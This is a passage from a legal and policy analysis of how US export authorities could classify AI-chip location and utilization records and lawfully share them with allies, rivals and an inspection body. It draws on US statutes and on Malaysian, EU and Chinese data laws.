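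The limits on distribution can undo this flexibility. One, NOFORN, bars release to any foreigner, so if BIS puts it on every chip record by default, someone has to review and remove it before each transfer. Another, REL TO, names the countries or organizations that may receive the document, so BIS could use it to mark a record for the ally from the beginning.

### How to keep the data shareable

BIS can avoid many of these problems by making a few choices before the first record arrives.

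The most useful step is to keep two separate databases. One would hold the basic entries (identifier, end user, site, and the date and result of the last check). The other would be classified and hold intelligence reports and analysis of failed checks. In a single database, a few secret entries could lead staff to treat all the data as secret.

Data from treaty partners need a third database. The order requires agencies to protect information that a foreign government supplied in confidence at least as well as that government requires, and anyone who uses information from a classified document must carry its markings forward. If BIS merged the rival's declaration with its own records, a report to the ally might contain something that the United States had promised the rival not to share. Foreign government information also includes what the United States produces under a joint arrangement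 that requires confidentiality. A monthly return that BIS prepares under an AI agreement could therefore qualify, so the agreement should specify how each side must protect the returns and who may see them.

BIS can also write **versions for release**. The order already tells classifiers, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum or to prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. The ally might get the basic entries without the analysis, and the rival might get a total for the host country or a yes-or-no answer on whether a declared batch passed its last check.

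The third choice is a **classification guide**, a document in which an original classification authority decides in advance which items staff must classify. The guide has to list the precise items, the level for each, the reason, and when the classification ends. Commerce has a department-wide guide, dated October 2020, but that is several years older than the proposals for a chip mandate. A guide for chip records might contain entries like these, all invented:

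| Information | Marking | Possible foreign recipients | Classification ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic entries for one batch or one country | CUI | Partners named in the Secretary's determination | Not classified |
| Utilization at one site | CUI | As above, with separate approval | Not classified |
| Sites and end users in all countries | Confidential | Allies with a suitable security agreement | After 3 years |
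| Methods and results of checks in all countries | Secret | The same allies, case by case | After 5 years |
| Intelligence behind a failed check | As the source agency marked it | Only with that agency's consent | As the source agency marked it |

The regulation does not require the column on foreign recipients, but including it would avoid arguments later. The periods are short because classifiers must first look for an end date less than ten years away that matches how long the information will stay sensitive. A list of where chips were in March 2028 will lose much of its value as companies replace them. Agencies must review their guides at least every five years, but a yearly review would be more sensible for AI chips.

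BIS should issue the guide before collection starts. Otherwise staff will have to decide whether to classify the data under pressure, perhaps after a foreign request has arrived. Late classification is also more work if a journalist has already requested the records under FOIA, because the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classified information must then take part in or direct the decision on each document.

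### Signs of over-classification

A classification guide helps only if it is good and people use it. In fiscal year 2024, ISOO examined nine guides from Commerce, the State Department and a defence research agency and found eight deficient. Some did not give the classification level for each item, and three gave inadequate reasons or left too much to the user's judgment. At another agency the guide was sound, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

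In the same report, ISOO's director described over-classification as a longstanding, systemic problem. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel at which the board's leaders and ISOO's director discussed how over-classification slows the exchange of intelligence.

The early signs of overclassification at BIS would probably be mundane. Staff might mark a whole spreadsheet Secret because of one column, or copy the marking from last month's file without checking the guide. They might classify every item for the maximum of 25 years, or justify classifying a list by calling it "sensitive" without describing the damage its disclosure would cause. BIS might classify the records of failed checks just after a critical news story. The ally's routine requests might also begin to take months because nobody could produce an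 unclassified version.

Anyone with authorized access who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it in writing, without giving detailed reasons. The agency may not retaliate against a challenge made in good faith. It should give its first written response within 60 days, and if it has not responded after 120 days, the challenger can go to an interagency appeals panel. Example Cloud and the treaty partners will usually lack this access, so BIS's own staff will have to raise most challenges.

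## Check the law of the country where the chips are

US law determines whether BIS may send a chip record abroad, while foreign law mainly affects whether BIS can get the record and whether a treaty partner can send its own data in return.

An official who has the Commerce Secretary's determination doesn't normally need a foreign government's permission too, because a foreign ban does not cancel a power under US law. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, for example, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against supplying evidence to foreigners did not stop an American court from ordering a company to produce it. But the company that supplied the data could be fined in its home country, prosecutors there could charge its local staff, and the supply of data might stop. A foreign government can limit BIS more directly when it supplies the data itself, on condition that BIS does not pass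 them on.

For each entry, the official should therefore find out where the data were stored, which country's law binds the person who handed them over, and whether a foreign government supplied any of them. In the invented record, these questions arise for Example Cloud's site and utilization figure, but not for BIS's own licence number.

### Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

Malaysia has made a real request similar to the invented ones. On 1 December 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that it had asked the United States for a list of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, to help it stop the chips from being shipped to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia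 asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

BIS may not have a good list of importers to share. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's licence files therefore probably name few of the companies that imported chips into Malaysia before then. Customs filings should name many of them, but releasing those filings requires a separate finding under title 13.

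The new rule will improve BIS's records. It exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement, but exporters have to report those transactions. With a national interest determination, BIS could share both the reports and the licence applications with Malaysia.

Malaysian law is not much of an obstacle. The country's data protection act covers personal data in commercial transactions, so it doesn't apply to information about a company's stock of chips. A Malaysian official who wanted to send Washington a classified file would need authority under the Official Secrets Act 1972, but that should be easy to get if the government wants to cooperate. The bigger problem is a gap in the data Malaysia collects. Since July 2025 it has required advance notice from anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips, but this rule doesn't produce records of chips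 arriving in the country, and it captures departures only when the exporter files.

Malaysian politics could be a harder obstacle. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the US rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia might therefore help BIS collect data from an American operator but object if BIS demanded the same data from a Chinese or Malaysian one.

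The trade agreement the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 commits Malaysia to cooperate on export controls and to keep its companies from undermining US controls. It takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures, so an official should check whether it is in force. Even if it is, a general promise to cooperate does not specify which chip records either side must supply, who may see them or what they may use them for. Malaysia had to ask for importers' names, which suggests that no working channel for sharing them existed.

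The United Arab Emirates made a similar promise in a framework announced in May 2025, undertaking to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42, on condition that it meet strict security and reporting requirements. Those reports give BIS data, but the duty to submit them does not amount to consent for the US government to pass them on. The official also has to know where in the Emirates the data centre is, because the federal data protection law does not cover companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws, such as Abu Dhabi Global Market.

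### The European Union

If Example Cloud's data centre were in Germany, most of the chip record would fall outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data, such as the names of the staff who escort an inspector, but not a company's name or a chip's serial number. Under Article 48, a foreign agency's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, although a company may be able to use another legal ground for the transfer. Fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. BIS can avoid most of these restrictions by leaving out the staff names.

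The EU's Data Act is a more awkward obstacle because it protects *non-personal* data that cloud providers hold in the EU. A provider may comply with a foreign agency's demand for this data if an international agreement supports the demand. If there is no agreement and complying could breach EU or national law, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system meets several conditions, including that a court or tribunal there can review the provider's objection.

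BIS would struggle to meet that condition, because section 1762 of ECRA removes most court review. The exemption that protects BIS from lawsuits at home could therefore give a German cloud company a reason to refuse BIS's demand for its utilization figures. BIS could reply that a licence condition is a term the company accepted and not a "decision" requiring disclosure. That is arguable, but a company shouldn't risk its business on it without advice. (The European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws in November 2025, so it is also worth checking the current text.)

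European trade secret law adds a smaller problem. The Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosures to public authorities that EU law or a member state's law requires or allows, but an American regulation doesn't count as either. If Example Cloud gave BIS a customer's confidential information without the customer's agreement, the customer could sue in Germany.

The ally in the invented case might be an EU country that has to send data back. National agencies issue most export licences in the EU, and the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets them share information with each other. That regulation applies the confidentiality rules of an older regulation on customs cooperation. Under those rules, the information may go only to people in the member states and EU institutions who need it, unless the country that supplied it agrees to another use. So if Germany's file on a suspicious broker includes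 a tip from France, Germany may need France's agreement before sending the file to the United States.

In their joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States said that the EU planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security requirements like the American ones. This political commitment is not the kind of agreement that would satisfy the Data Act.

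### China

The US controls aim to limit China's access to chips, but China still receives some American chips under licence, and as a party to an AI agreement it would have to declare its own chips. The main restriction is Article 36 of its Data Security Law, which bars any organization or individual in China from giving data stored on the mainland to a foreign "justice or law enforcement" institution without official approval, as translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) explains that this also binds multinational companies operating in China.

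BIS employs criminal investigators, so it may well count as a law enforcement institution. The ordinary fine for a company is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases the fine rises to 5 million yuan, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licences. The managers responsible can also be fined.

Whether Article 36 applies depends on where the data are stored. An operator in Shanghai needs the Chinese government's approval to send BIS its inventory. If a chip in Shanghai responds to a landmark server in Tokyo, the server creates the log in Japan, and Article 36 may not apply. But the law also allows China to pursue people for handling data abroad in ways that harm its national security, so the chipmaker's Chinese subsidiary would still be at legal risk.

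The inspection body isn't a foreign country's institution, so Article 36 probably doesn't cover it, but other Chinese restrictions could apply. Companies need a security assessment before they export anything the authorities have designated "important data". The Export Control Law forbids people in China from giving foreigners export-control information that could endanger national security. A list of chips in military or government data centres could be a state secret, and sending state secrets abroad is a serious crime.

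In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees. Decree 834, on supply chains, lets the authorities act against anyone who breaks Chinese law by investigating supply chains or collecting information on them in China. Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (Yu, Jiang and Jia, 2026) describes it as a ban on unauthorized audits, whereas CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* finds no new prohibition in it, only a link to existing ones. CMS's reading fits the text better, because the decree applies only to activities that already break another rule. But the existing rules are broad, so a private auditor counting chips in Shanghai could still be at risk. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that China fined the American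 consultancy Mintz Group about $1.5 million in 2023 under the Statistics Law, reportedly over supply-chain research.

Decree 835 is a blocking law, meaning one that forbids people to comply with certain foreign laws. It works as follows, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*:

1. The government's legal department examines a foreign measure, asking whether it breaches international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China's interests.
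2. If the department identifies the measure as improper, it may announce this. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so.
3. A Chinese citizen or organization that has to comply can apply for an exemption.
4. Anyone the measure injures can sue those who carried it out. The government can also issue prohibition orders, and punish people who disobey them with fines and limits on sending data abroad.

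A chip mandate would be an obvious candidate for designation. If China designated it, a Chinese data centre would need an exemption to admit BIS's auditors, and Nvidia's Chinese subsidiary would need one to forward location logs. Debevoise points out that the ban seems to cover foreigners too, but only Chinese persons and organizations (including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries) can apply for an exemption.

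It is hard to predict how often China will use these powers, but companies should take the risk seriously. Debevoise found in April that China had used its earlier countermeasures relatively rarely. Since then, the commerce ministry has issued its first blocking order against US sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its new chip rule (Stanciuc 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

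The same laws allow for an agreement between governments. Article 36 directs the Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity, and Decree 835 allows governments to settle conflicts of jurisdiction by treaty or consultation. China could therefore approve exchanges under an AI agreement while continuing to punish a company that answered BIS on its own. Chinese officials would still need legal authority to send companies' data abroad, because Article 38 of the Data Security Law obliges them to protect commercial secrets, much as the Trade Secrets Act obliges American officials.

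### When another government supplied the data

Governments usually share confidential information on condition that the recipient not pass it to a third country without their consent. The condition may be in a security agreement, a customs treaty or the letter sent with the file. If the United States broke it, it could violate an agreement and would discourage the other government from sharing again.

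The rule applies only to information that a government supplied. It gives the host country no veto over an address that Example Cloud gave BIS directly, but it probably does give the host a veto over a report that the host's own inspectors sent BIS after counting the chips. A host that admits American inspectors might also make them agree to use the results only for export enforcement, and BIS would then need the host's permission to give the results to the inspection body.

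This is manageable with two governments, but each extra country makes it harder. Malaysia has said it is working with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). If Washington gave Malaysia the importers' names under the usual condition, Malaysia would have to ask Washington before showing them to Singapore, even if the suspicious shipment had passed through both countries.

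Suppose an AI agreement has ten parties, and the United States receives a monthly declaration from each of the other nine. To forward each declaration to the remaining eight parties, the United States could need up to 72 permissions a month (9 × 8). One refusal could also hold up a joint report.

Publishing only totals doesn't always solve this. Suppose the nine declarations add up to 900,000 chips. Eight countries let the United States reveal their figures, which add up to 780,000, but the ninth refuses. Anyone who sees the total and the eight figures can work out that the ninth country has 120,000.

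The multilateral convention on tax cooperation lets a party pass information it has received to another party if the country that supplied it authorizes this beforehand. An AI agreement could include this authorization in its terms, so that every country that joins consents to named entries going to all parties and to the inspection body. Countries could still require separate consent for sharing more sensitive data, such as utilization. Alternatively, each party could file routine data directly with the inspection body, so that no other party would need to forward it. Neither arrangement would cover an ally's confidential tip about a smuggler, and neither should, because allies would stop sending tips if the rival could read them.

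### What the June 2026 amendment would require

The June 2026 U.S. House amendment briefly addresses foreign law. Commerce must propose regulations for the chip mandate within 270 days of enactment, and when it does, it must "propose and clarify" how they can apply in countries with data-localization or data-privacy laws. It must also provide flexibility if those laws "require novel or flexible approaches".

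This is useful, but it concerns the collection of data, not what BIS does with it afterwards. It also doesn't mention blocking laws, state secrets or trade secrets, which cause most of the difficulty in China and some of it in Europe. It would be sensible for Commerce to cover them in the same proposal, since a company needs one answer about whether it can comply.

Letting the method of checking chips vary by country creates a problem for a treaty. If Commerce accepted company attestations in Germany and required on-site audits in Malaysia, each method might satisfy local law, but a treaty partner would have a detailed inventory from Malaysia and little more than the companies' word from Germany.

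### Which remedies would work

**Consent as a licence condition** is the quickest remedy. Before any chips ship, BIS could require the end user to agree that BIS may collect specified entries and pass them to named governments. This would deal with Example Cloud's own trade secrets. But Example Cloud can't waive its customers' rights, so it would have to put matching terms in its contracts with them. Relying on employees' consent under the GDPR is also unsafe, because an employee can seldom refuse freely. And a private company's consent can't replace the Chinese government's approval. A licence condition also doesn't cover chips that are already abroad, and buyers whose transactions need no licence would be covered only if BIS attached the terms to the exemption.

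**Local storage** would keep the detailed file in the host country and send only answers abroad. BIS might ask whether all 512 chips passed their last check and receive a yes or no, without the rack map or staff names. This fits European law well, provided that nobody in Washington can log in to the file, since remote access can count as a transfer. It fits Chinese law less well because the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information. Even a "yes" could therefore need approval, although the authorities would presumably approve it more readily than the full file.

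The drawback is that BIS has to trust whoever answers. Each month, the operator could send BIS a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone later changed a serial number, the file would no longer match the code. The operator should include a secret random number in the calculation so that BIS can't work out the contents by trying likely entries. A matching code wouldn't prove that the file was accurate to begin with, so someone would still have to inspect the chips.

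**Government-to-government terms** take longer to negotiate but are the most reliable option. The host country collects the data under its own law and sends them under an agreement, so the company doesn't have to choose which government to obey. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone can trace resold chips through foreign companies without such terms. An agreement would also meet the condition in the EU's Data Act and give the Chinese authorities a basis for approval.

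Such terms still depend on day-to-day cooperation. In 2004, the United States and China agreed on procedures for American end-use checks, under which China's commerce ministry arranged the visits. Delays later became so serious that in October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of restricting companies whose government prevented checks for 60 days. A chip agreement should therefore set a deadline for answering each request and state what happens if a party misses it.

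A short exchange of letters may be enough for the ally's single investigation. The rival and the inspection body want data every month from many companies, so they need a binding agreement that the host countries have joined or accepted. Without one, a host country could stop its companies from supplying further records, even if US law fully authorized BIS to share them.

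## Share under existing powers, without a new statute

The Commerce Secretary can already authorize most of the hypothetical transfers by making a national interest determination. For a single request, the Secretary only needs to sign one document. For regular sharing, the Secretary could put a standing determination into the export regulations, as the State Department did for arms exports at least twenty years ago. Although the President signs it, an executive agreement alone protects the official who sends the data much less than either kind of determination.

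The table ranks the routes by how safely an official could rely on each one alone. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | Who acts | How fast | What it can override | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | President, with two-thirds of the Senate | Years | Earlier statutes that conflict with it | Withdrawal or a later statute |
| Standing determination by rule | Commerce Secretary | Months | ECRA's confidentiality clause and probably the Trade Secrets Act | A new rule |
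| Single determination | Commerce Secretary | Days or weeks | The same laws, for the transfer it names | A decision by the Secretary |
| Company consent in a licence | BIS and the company | From the next licence | The company's own objections, but no statute | BIS drops the condition from new licences |
| Executive agreement alone | President | Months or years | Probably no secrecy statute | A decision by the President |

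Neither kind of determination lifts the separate secrecy rules on customs filings or Defense Production Act surveys. A new Secretary can stop future transfers, but nobody can recall data already sent.

### The State Department's standing determination

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and other military goods under the Arms Export Control Act. Its rule on sharing the resulting records is 22 CFR 120.21(d), which appears in the eCFR's *Disclosure of information*. Under the rule, the Secretary of State has determined that two kinds of disclosure are in the national interest:

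1. "Furnishing information to foreign governments for law enforcement or regulatory purposes"
2. Furnishing information to foreign governments and other US agencies "in the context of multilateral or bilateral export regimes", such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (on chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (on conventional arms and dual-use goods)

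The rule is very broad. It does not name any countries, limit the kinds of information or require the recipient to keep anything secret. If a foreign customs service asks about a suspicious arms shipment, the official can rely on the existing determination without needing a new one.

The rule's two items date from April 2006 or earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has them under a different section number, and that section's amendment history ends in April 2006.

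The determination rests on section 38(e) of the Arms Export Control Act, which applies the confidentiality rule in the law on civilian exports. The amendment notes at CustomsMobile show that section 38(e) first referred to the export law of 1969 and then, from 1979, to section 12(c) of the Export Administration Act. In 2022 Congress changed the reference to section 1761(h) of ECRA, which also protects chip records. The State Department is therefore using the same power for arms that the Commerce Secretary has for chips.

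Since 1996, the countries, types and quantities in arms licences have been public unless the President determines that releasing them would be against the national interest. Congress made no similar disclosure rule for chips, so even the number of chips licensed for one country may be confidential until the Commerce Secretary decides otherwise.

### Could Commerce do the same?

The confidentiality clause does not prevent BIS from sharing export-control data on AI chips with foreign governments under existing powers. BIS cannot use the State Department's rule, because that rule covers arms-licensing records, but the Commerce Secretary could issue a similar one.

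The procedure would be no harder. The State Department treats arms export control as a foreign affairs function, exempt from much of the APA and from judicial review under it. Section 1762 of ECRA gives BIS a similar exemption, but it must notify Congress before changing the export regulations.

Congress gave the decision on ECRA records to the Commerce Secretary. Commerce still has good reason to consult the State Department, which conducts foreign relations and may be a better judge of what other governments should see. Long practice does not prove that a power exists, but the State Department's determination had been in the regulations for at least sixteen years when Congress rewrote section 38(e) in 2022, and Congress did not restrict it. This is modest evidence that Congress accepts the practice, since it may not have considered the determination at all.

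The strongest reason for caution is that a list of every large chip buyer in a country is commercially valuable to competitors, some of which a rival government may own. If Commerce copied the phrase "regulatory purposes" from the State Department's wording without adding limits, BIS could send that list to almost any ministry with a plausible request. Other parts of the wording would be too narrow, because an agreement to limit AI development is not clearly an "export regime" and an international inspection body is not a foreign government.

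A Commerce rule should therefore limit the recipients and entries as carefully as a single determination would, and require a written promise of secrecy before any disclosure. As in the State Department's wording, the finding should cover particular *disclosures*, without declaring that the information itself should be released.

### What already goes to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States already sends some export data to other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The rules are in part 743 (*Special Reporting and Notification*) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations.

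For certain firearms, BIS takes figures from customs filings and reports the quantity and recipient country. Wassenaar members exchange such information every six months on deliveries to governments outside the group. The regulation lists 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. This is a useful precedent for sharing with a rival, but the data are only totals. The regulation also does not identify the legal power that lets BIS use confidential customs filings this way, so an official could not cite the regulation as authority for sending a company's record.

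Twice a year, exporters report to BIS their exports of dual-use goods on Wassenaar's "Sensitive List" that go to non-member countries under certain licence exceptions or the Validated End User programme for pre-approved customers. For each export, the company gives the product's classification, the number of units and the country of final destination. It does not report the buyer, the site, serial numbers or any reexports. The regulation does not specify what BIS passes on to other Wassenaar members, but these reports could supply little more than those three facts and the exporter's name.

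At this level of detail, the invented record would show only "512 units", a product classification and the host country's name. The ally could not use that to find a broker who bought diverted chips. The rival could at least compare it with the American declaration's total for that country, but could not check that the chips were where the declaration placed them.

BIS collects more detail for its own use. When a company ships certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries, it has until the end of the following month to report the licence number, the end user's name and address, and the serial numbers. Those reports go to BIS's enforcement analysts, and part 743 has no provision for sending them abroad.

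The United States adopted its AI chip controls outside Wassenaar, so the twice-yearly reports do not automatically cover advanced AI chips. But BIS can add new reports to part 743. In January 2025 it added one that requires factories making advanced chips for certain designers to report the products and quantities every quarter. A similar report on exports by country would give BIS totals that it could share with treaty partners under a standing determination, without building a register of individual chips.

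### Company consent through licence conditions

BIS could make consent to sharing a condition of a chip licence. A hypothetical condition might read: "The end user agrees that BIS may give the identifiers, site, last check and monthly utilization of these chips to the governments and bodies listed below, which must keep them confidential."

Getting a company's consent to share its data would help most with the utilization figure, which a national interest determination may not cover. A company that had consented would have few grounds to sue. It would also struggle to claim compensation for a lost trade secret, because it had accepted the disclosure in return for the chips.

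If Nvidia or a server builder applies for the licence, it cannot consent on behalf of Example Cloud. BIS would therefore need Example Cloud's signature and proof that Example Cloud's contracts with its customers allow the disclosure.

A company's consent also does not replace the Secretary's determination. Neither ECRA's confidentiality clause, as printed in the U.S. Code, nor the Trade Secrets Act has an exception for information that a company agrees to release. A prosecution would be very unlikely if the company had agreed in writing, but an official should not have to depend on that.

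A different condition could avoid this problem by requiring the *company* to send the data directly to the treaty partner. The Trade Secrets Act would not apply, because no federal employee would disclose anything. ECRA's clause restricts the government's release of its files, so it would not stop the company from sending its own copy. The company would still have to comply with the law of the country where the chips are, and the exporter could not send its official customs filing.

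BIS has wide discretion over licences, and section 1762 leaves a company few ways to challenge a condition in court. A condition that helps to detect diversion is still much safer legally than one that serves only to check a limit on AI development, because the company could argue that Congress had not authorised BIS to use export licences for the second purpose. BIS could reduce this risk by explaining in the licence how the reports help to enforce the controls.

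### What an executive agreement adds

Executive agreements do not need the Senate's consent. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, cites estimates that they make up more than 90% of US international agreements. Some rest on a statute and some on an earlier treaty. A "sole" executive agreement rests only on the President's constitutional powers and gives an official the least protection.

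Courts often assess presidential action using a scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case of 1952. The President's position is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. An agreement the President makes without Congress to share utilization figures that companies volunteered would probably fall in the weakest category, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids the disclosure unless another law authorizes it. If the same agreement covers licence records and the Commerce Secretary has made a determination, Congress has already authorized their release.

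It therefore makes sense to use the two together. The agreement would set out the governments' promises to each other, such as secrecy, deadlines and data in return, and the determination would authorize BIS to send its share of the data.

This combination also strengthens the case that the President may conclude the agreement. Mulligan describes a theory that the President needs no specific authority if existing law allows the government to carry out the agreement, domestic law does not have to change, and Congress has not expressly opposed it. The Obama administration used a similar argument to defend an agreement on counterfeit goods. Critics reply that every agreement needs authority from the Constitution, a treaty or a statute. The theory seems reasonable for confidential exchanges about exports, but it would be a weak basis for a broad agreement to limit AI.

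Arms control law sets a firmer limit. Under 22 U.S.C. 2573, the executive branch generally may not commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. An agreement to exchange records of commercial chips does not impose such a limit. An agreement that also capped the military's computing power might well do so, and the data exchange could fail with it.

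The executive branch also cannot keep most such agreements from Congress. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the Secretary of State had to send Congress the text of an executive agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. Since September 2023, stricter rules have required the Secretary to report monthly and explain the legal authority for each agreement. The executive branch must also report and publish non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, so calling a chip-data arrangement with a rival a "memorandum of understanding" would probably not avoid the duty. The rule on non-binding instruments exempts those that rely on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, but Commerce would be relying on its own authorities.

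A routine letter about a single investigation by the ally would probably be too minor to report. Commerce should still ask the State Department's lawyers before signing it, since they handle the reports.

### When a treaty changes US law

A treaty can bind the United States internationally without giving a BIS official any power to send a file. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). US authorities had failed to inform 51 Mexican nationals, including José Ernesto Medellín, of their right to contact their consulate. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that this broke a treaty and entitled the 51 to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then directed state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas, where Medellín had been sentenced to death for murder, refused because he had raised the issue too late.

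The Supreme Court sided with Texas, six to three. It held that a treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute implementing it, or if the treaty itself shows that it should take effect directly and the Senate approved it on that understanding. The United Nations Charter did not meet that test. Each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, which the Court read as a promise of future action by the political branches. The President alone could not turn that promise into domestic law.

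Whether an AI treaty would let BIS share data therefore depends heavily on its wording. A treaty that said "Each party undertakes to exchange chip data" would probably give BIS no new power to share data. One that said "The Secretary of Commerce may give the entries in Annex 1 to the other parties, notwithstanding any domestic law on confidentiality" names an official, a power and the data, so it could take effect without a new statute, provided that the Senate did not attach a declaration to the contrary.

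Even the weaker draft would be useful. The justices accepted that the President may use other lawful means to carry out a treaty that is not self-executing. A determination under ECRA is one of those means, and the treaty would help the Secretary explain why sharing serves the national interest. But the treaty would not help with data that the determination cannot cover, such as a figure volunteered outside ECRA.

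A self-executing treaty ranks equally with a federal statute, so if the two conflict, courts apply the later one. If the Senate approved the second draft in 2027 and Congress passed a chip mandate with an absolute secrecy clause in 2028, American courts would apply the secrecy clause. The United States would still owe the other parties the data under international law.

Treaties are also slow, even between close allies. The United States signed treaties on defence trade with Britain and Australia in 2007, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 2010, according to CustomsMobile. Congress specified that the treaties would not modify any law or regulation except the Arms Export Control Act and its regulations. An AI treaty with similar limits could not override ECRA's confidentiality clause or the Trade Secrets Act.

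### Which route would hold for each request

For the ally's investigation, a single determination is the best choice because it is quick and the purpose resembles the law-enforcement sharing that the State Department already permits for arms. If more requests follow, Commerce should issue a standing determination for that ally and others like it. This would probably hold in court for anything BIS collected under ECRA. It would fail if staff also sent the matching customs filing without the separate finding required to share it.

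The **rival's** request needs an agreement, because Washington wants the rival's records in return and the rival has to promise secrecy. An executive agreement together with a determination for a class of records would probably make most of the transfers lawful, but a new President could abandon the agreement, a new Secretary could withdraw the determination, and Congress could forbid the transfers at any time. Knowing this, the rival might hold back its own data. A self-executing treaty would be more durable, but it would be very hard to get two-thirds of the Senate to support sending chip records to the country that the controls target. Existing powers are most likely to sustain the part of the request that covers national totals, as under Wassenaar.

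Commerce would have to name the **inspection body** expressly in a standing determination, because the State Department's wording covers only governments. That should be enough to share the identifiers and sites that BIS collected under ECRA. Utilization figures would better come from Example Cloud, under a licence condition requiring it to report directly to the body. The body would still lack regular data on chips outside the licensing system, including those that never left the United States, and neither measure would give its inspectors the right to enter an American data centre.

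## Compare US statutes that already allow sharing with foreign regulators and allies

Congress has passed several laws that let officials share companies' secrets with foreign governments, and the laws differ mainly in which governments qualify. Two investment laws allow disclosure only to the government of an "ally or partner". The drug law requires a senior official to certify first that the foreign government can protect trade secrets. The tax law requires the foreign government to have an information-exchange agreement with the United States but not to be friendly, so this is the only one of these tests that a rival could easily pass.

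None of these laws authorizes BIS to share chip records, because each covers only information that an agency collects under it. They are useful as models for drafting a new statute and as evidence of what Congress has been willing to accept.

### Investment laws that name an "ally or partner"

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Before Congress reformed the process in 2018, the committee's confidentiality rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 800.702 Confidentiality*, 2018) had an exception for legal proceedings but none for foreign governments.

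The reform added one. Section 4565(c) of title 50 in the U.S. Code now permits disclosure to "any foreign governmental entity of a United States ally or partner", on four conditions:

- The information is important to the committee's own national security analysis or actions.
- The chairperson alone directs and authorizes the disclosure.
- The disclosure goes no further than national security requires.
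- Appropriate confidentiality and classification requirements apply.

The law also provides that the chairperson "should" set up a formal process with allies and partners, with regular meetings and exchanges about "specific technologies and entities acquiring such technologies". That description fits chip records, but the word "should" allows the chairperson to decline.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell how often CFIUS has used this power. CFIUS keeps even the existence of a filing confidential because, it says, it relies heavily on voluntary filings, which companies might delay if they feared disclosure. This worry would be smaller under a chip mandate, which would compel companies to report, but it would still apply to anything a company volunteers, such as Example Cloud's utilization figure.

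The outbound-investment law restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors, in countries of concern. Congress enacted its confidentiality section on 18 December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 4588. Exemption from disclosure*. Paragraph (b)(3) repeats the CFIUS wording almost exactly, but replaces the chairperson with the Treasury Secretary. Congress has therefore used this formula twice in seven years, and a committee drafting a chip clause in a hurry would probably use it again.

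It would need at least one change, because both statutes require the information to be important to the *American* agency's analysis or actions. The ally's suspicion that Example Cloud resold some of the 512 chips would easily meet that test, because BIS wants to catch diversion too. But if the ally wanted the record to investigate a plot to sabotage its own data centres, that might matter very little to BIS, however important it was to the ally. Treasury's existing outbound regulation also covers information that is important to the recipient's own national security work.

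The outbound law has a further exception, paragraph (b)(6), for information Treasury has "gathered" if disclosure is in the national security interest. It doesn't specify who may receive the information or who decides that disclosure is in that interest. Read literally, it would let Treasury send a file to a rival government, but then the limit to allies and partners in (b)(3) would have very little effect. The only example in (b)(6) is the publication of anonymized data, so the exception looks better suited to totals than to named companies' files.

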